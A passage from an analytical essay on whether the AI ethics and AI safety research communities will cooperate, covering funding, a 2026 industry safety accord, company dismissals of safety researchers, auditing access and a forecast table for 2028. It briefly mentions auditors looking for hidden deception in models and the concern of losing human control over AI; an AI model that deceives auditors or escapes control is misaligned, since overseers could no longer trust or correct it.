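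Both communities lost some official support. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions for the American institute's research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and instead asked partners to reduce "ideological bias". The government still wanted tests that many safety researchers already ran, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but it no longer wanted tests for racial discrimination.

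Officials have taken up the part of AI safety that fits national security and set aside the question of whether anyone should build superintelligence. Evans would probably call this transmutation, as when a federal commission reduced the complaint about playing God to a question of safety.

The White House accord of September 2026 creates more demand. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

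The safety teams will need people who can find dangerous abilities in a model, which favours the AI safety community. It is less clear who will do the auditing. Ethics researchers have tested companies' products since at least *Gender Shades*, and safety researchers know how to look for deception. But an auditor of internal controls mainly checks whether a company has followed its own procedures. Accountants and computer security firms already do this, and might take the work from both communities, as bioethicists took over questions from theologians.

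American demand is also weak because the accord is voluntary. Swenson notes that Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, though he has been somewhat open to further rules. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, talk more about regulation. The covid dispute showed that an election can, within months, change which experts a government listens to.

Demand for AI ethics is stronger in places with laws against discrimination by AI. A company that sells hiring software in Europe will have to show that it has managed the risk of bias once the EU's rules apply, which may not be until December 2027. If that date holds, it should be clear during 2028 whether companies hire ethics researchers to do this work or treat it as paperwork.

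### Who employs the researchers

Technology companies cut their ethics teams early. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year. OpenAI also dissolved a safety team, the group it had set up to control superhuman AI, in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. But companies kept hiring safety researchers, partly because a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell.

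As a result, the two communities now have different weaknesses. Ethics researchers depend more on universities and foundations, which pay less but have no AI products to protect. Many safety researchers work for the companies whose models they are supposed to judge.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 9 October 2026 shows the risk. According to the Associated Press, the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and say OpenAI put its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI's stated objection was to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open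 disagreement. OpenAI replied that its decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

As with Gebru's departure from Google, the employer cites conduct and the researchers suspect the real issue was their work. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the investigation's evidence. Even if the researchers are right, a dismissal puts pressure on staff but doesn't by itself prove capture. Capture would be visible if OpenAI's remaining staff stopped publishing on certain dangers, or told METR less, while researchers at other companies carried on as before.

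A subtler sign is that company researchers ask for less than outside campaigners do. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on a July statement whose signatories asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down if this ever became necessary. Two months later, campaigners outside the companies demanded an immediate stop. Employment may have moderated the insiders' demands, but people who want AI development to stop at once seldom apply for jobs at Anthropic in the first place. Senior executives signed too, so employees could sign without defying their employers.

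The declaration's endorsers fit the same pattern. A few engineers and scientists list Google or Meta as their employer, but no endorser lists Anthropic or OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute was able to keep companies out of its New Orleans meeting because much of its money came from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. AI safety may therefore divide between people inside the companies and people outside them, and those outside may find it easier to work with ethics researchers than with their former colleagues.

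### Shared venues and methods

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by Russell, takes its name from both communities and held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. A conference gives people from the two sides a chance to meet, and personal ties often come before coalitions, but attending one takes little commitment. Social epidemiologists became a settled part of their field through jobs, training programmes and a chapter in the standard textbook. If the association started to train young researchers or run a journal that both communities' employers respected, that would be better evidence of a lasting connection.

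Auditing is the most promising shared method. In 2024 Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, and his colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only question a model and read its answers will miss faults. An auditor who can also examine the model's internal workings, its training data and the developer's records can find out more. This wider access would help someone looking for racial bias as much as someone looking for hidden deception.

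Casper's co-authors included Krueger, Tegmark and Jérémy Scheurer, who had tested GPT-4 as a simulated stock trader. They presented the paper at FAccT, the main ethics conference. Most of them came from the safety side, so this was one community bringing an argument to the other rather than a collaboration between the two.

The historical cases give only modest reason to expect cooperation. Ehrlich and Commoner used the same equation for years without a joint project. The four pairs that did cooperate had a limited task, and agreeing on what access auditors need would be such a task for AI ethics and AI safety. Both communities can also offer figures that an official could use, such as error rates by race or the share of attempted cyberattacks in which a model succeeds. Neither has a comparable figure for its deepest concern, which is an unequal society for AI ethics and the loss of human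 control for AI safety. Patrons who want measurable results may therefore fund the tests and neglect these concerns.

### What to look for by 2028

In the table below, "strong" means the forecast has about a four in five chance of being right, "moderate" about two in three, and "weak" only slightly better than even. These figures are judgements, because eleven historical cases are too few for exact odds.

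| Predictor | Outcome it points to | Strength | What would count against it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common opponent | More joint campaigns between safety organisations and other campaign groups | Strong | No new campaign or lawsuit to which both commit money or staff |
| Common opponent | Joint demands by leading ethics and safety researchers | Weak | Gebru, AI Now and similar critics still stay out of every joint demand |
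| Government demand | Official standing for safety researchers who test for weapons and hacking | Moderate | Governments give the work to accountants, or require tests for discrimination on equal terms |
| Measurable target | More money for tests than for research on inequality or loss of control | Moderate | A large public programme on either subject without a numerical target |
| Dependence on companies | Company safety teams avoid findings that would hurt their employers | Moderate | They publish such findings about as often as independent researchers do |
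| Shared people and methods | A common standard for auditors' access, but no merger | Weak | Each community publishes its own standard and ignores the other's |

Some of these forecasts depend on decisions due soon. If the minimum standards expected in January 2027 include tests for discrimination, ethics researchers will have a role in the new auditing work, and the forecast about government demand will already look doubtful. If the standards cover only security and dangerous abilities, ethics researchers will have little reason to help write the next version.

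Congress could make cooperation more likely by requiring independent audits. Both communities could then bargain over specifics, including how many tests to devote to each kind of harm. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and a divided Congress would struggle to override him.

A coordinated slowdown would probably have the opposite effect. Campaigners against AI companies could divide if the companies granted what some of them wanted, as the antiwar coalition did when it lost its Republican opponents. But a slowdown with public inspections and liability for past harm might satisfy both Krueger and Greer. Greer would have a reason to campaign against one that exempted the companies from competition law and left them to supervise themselves.
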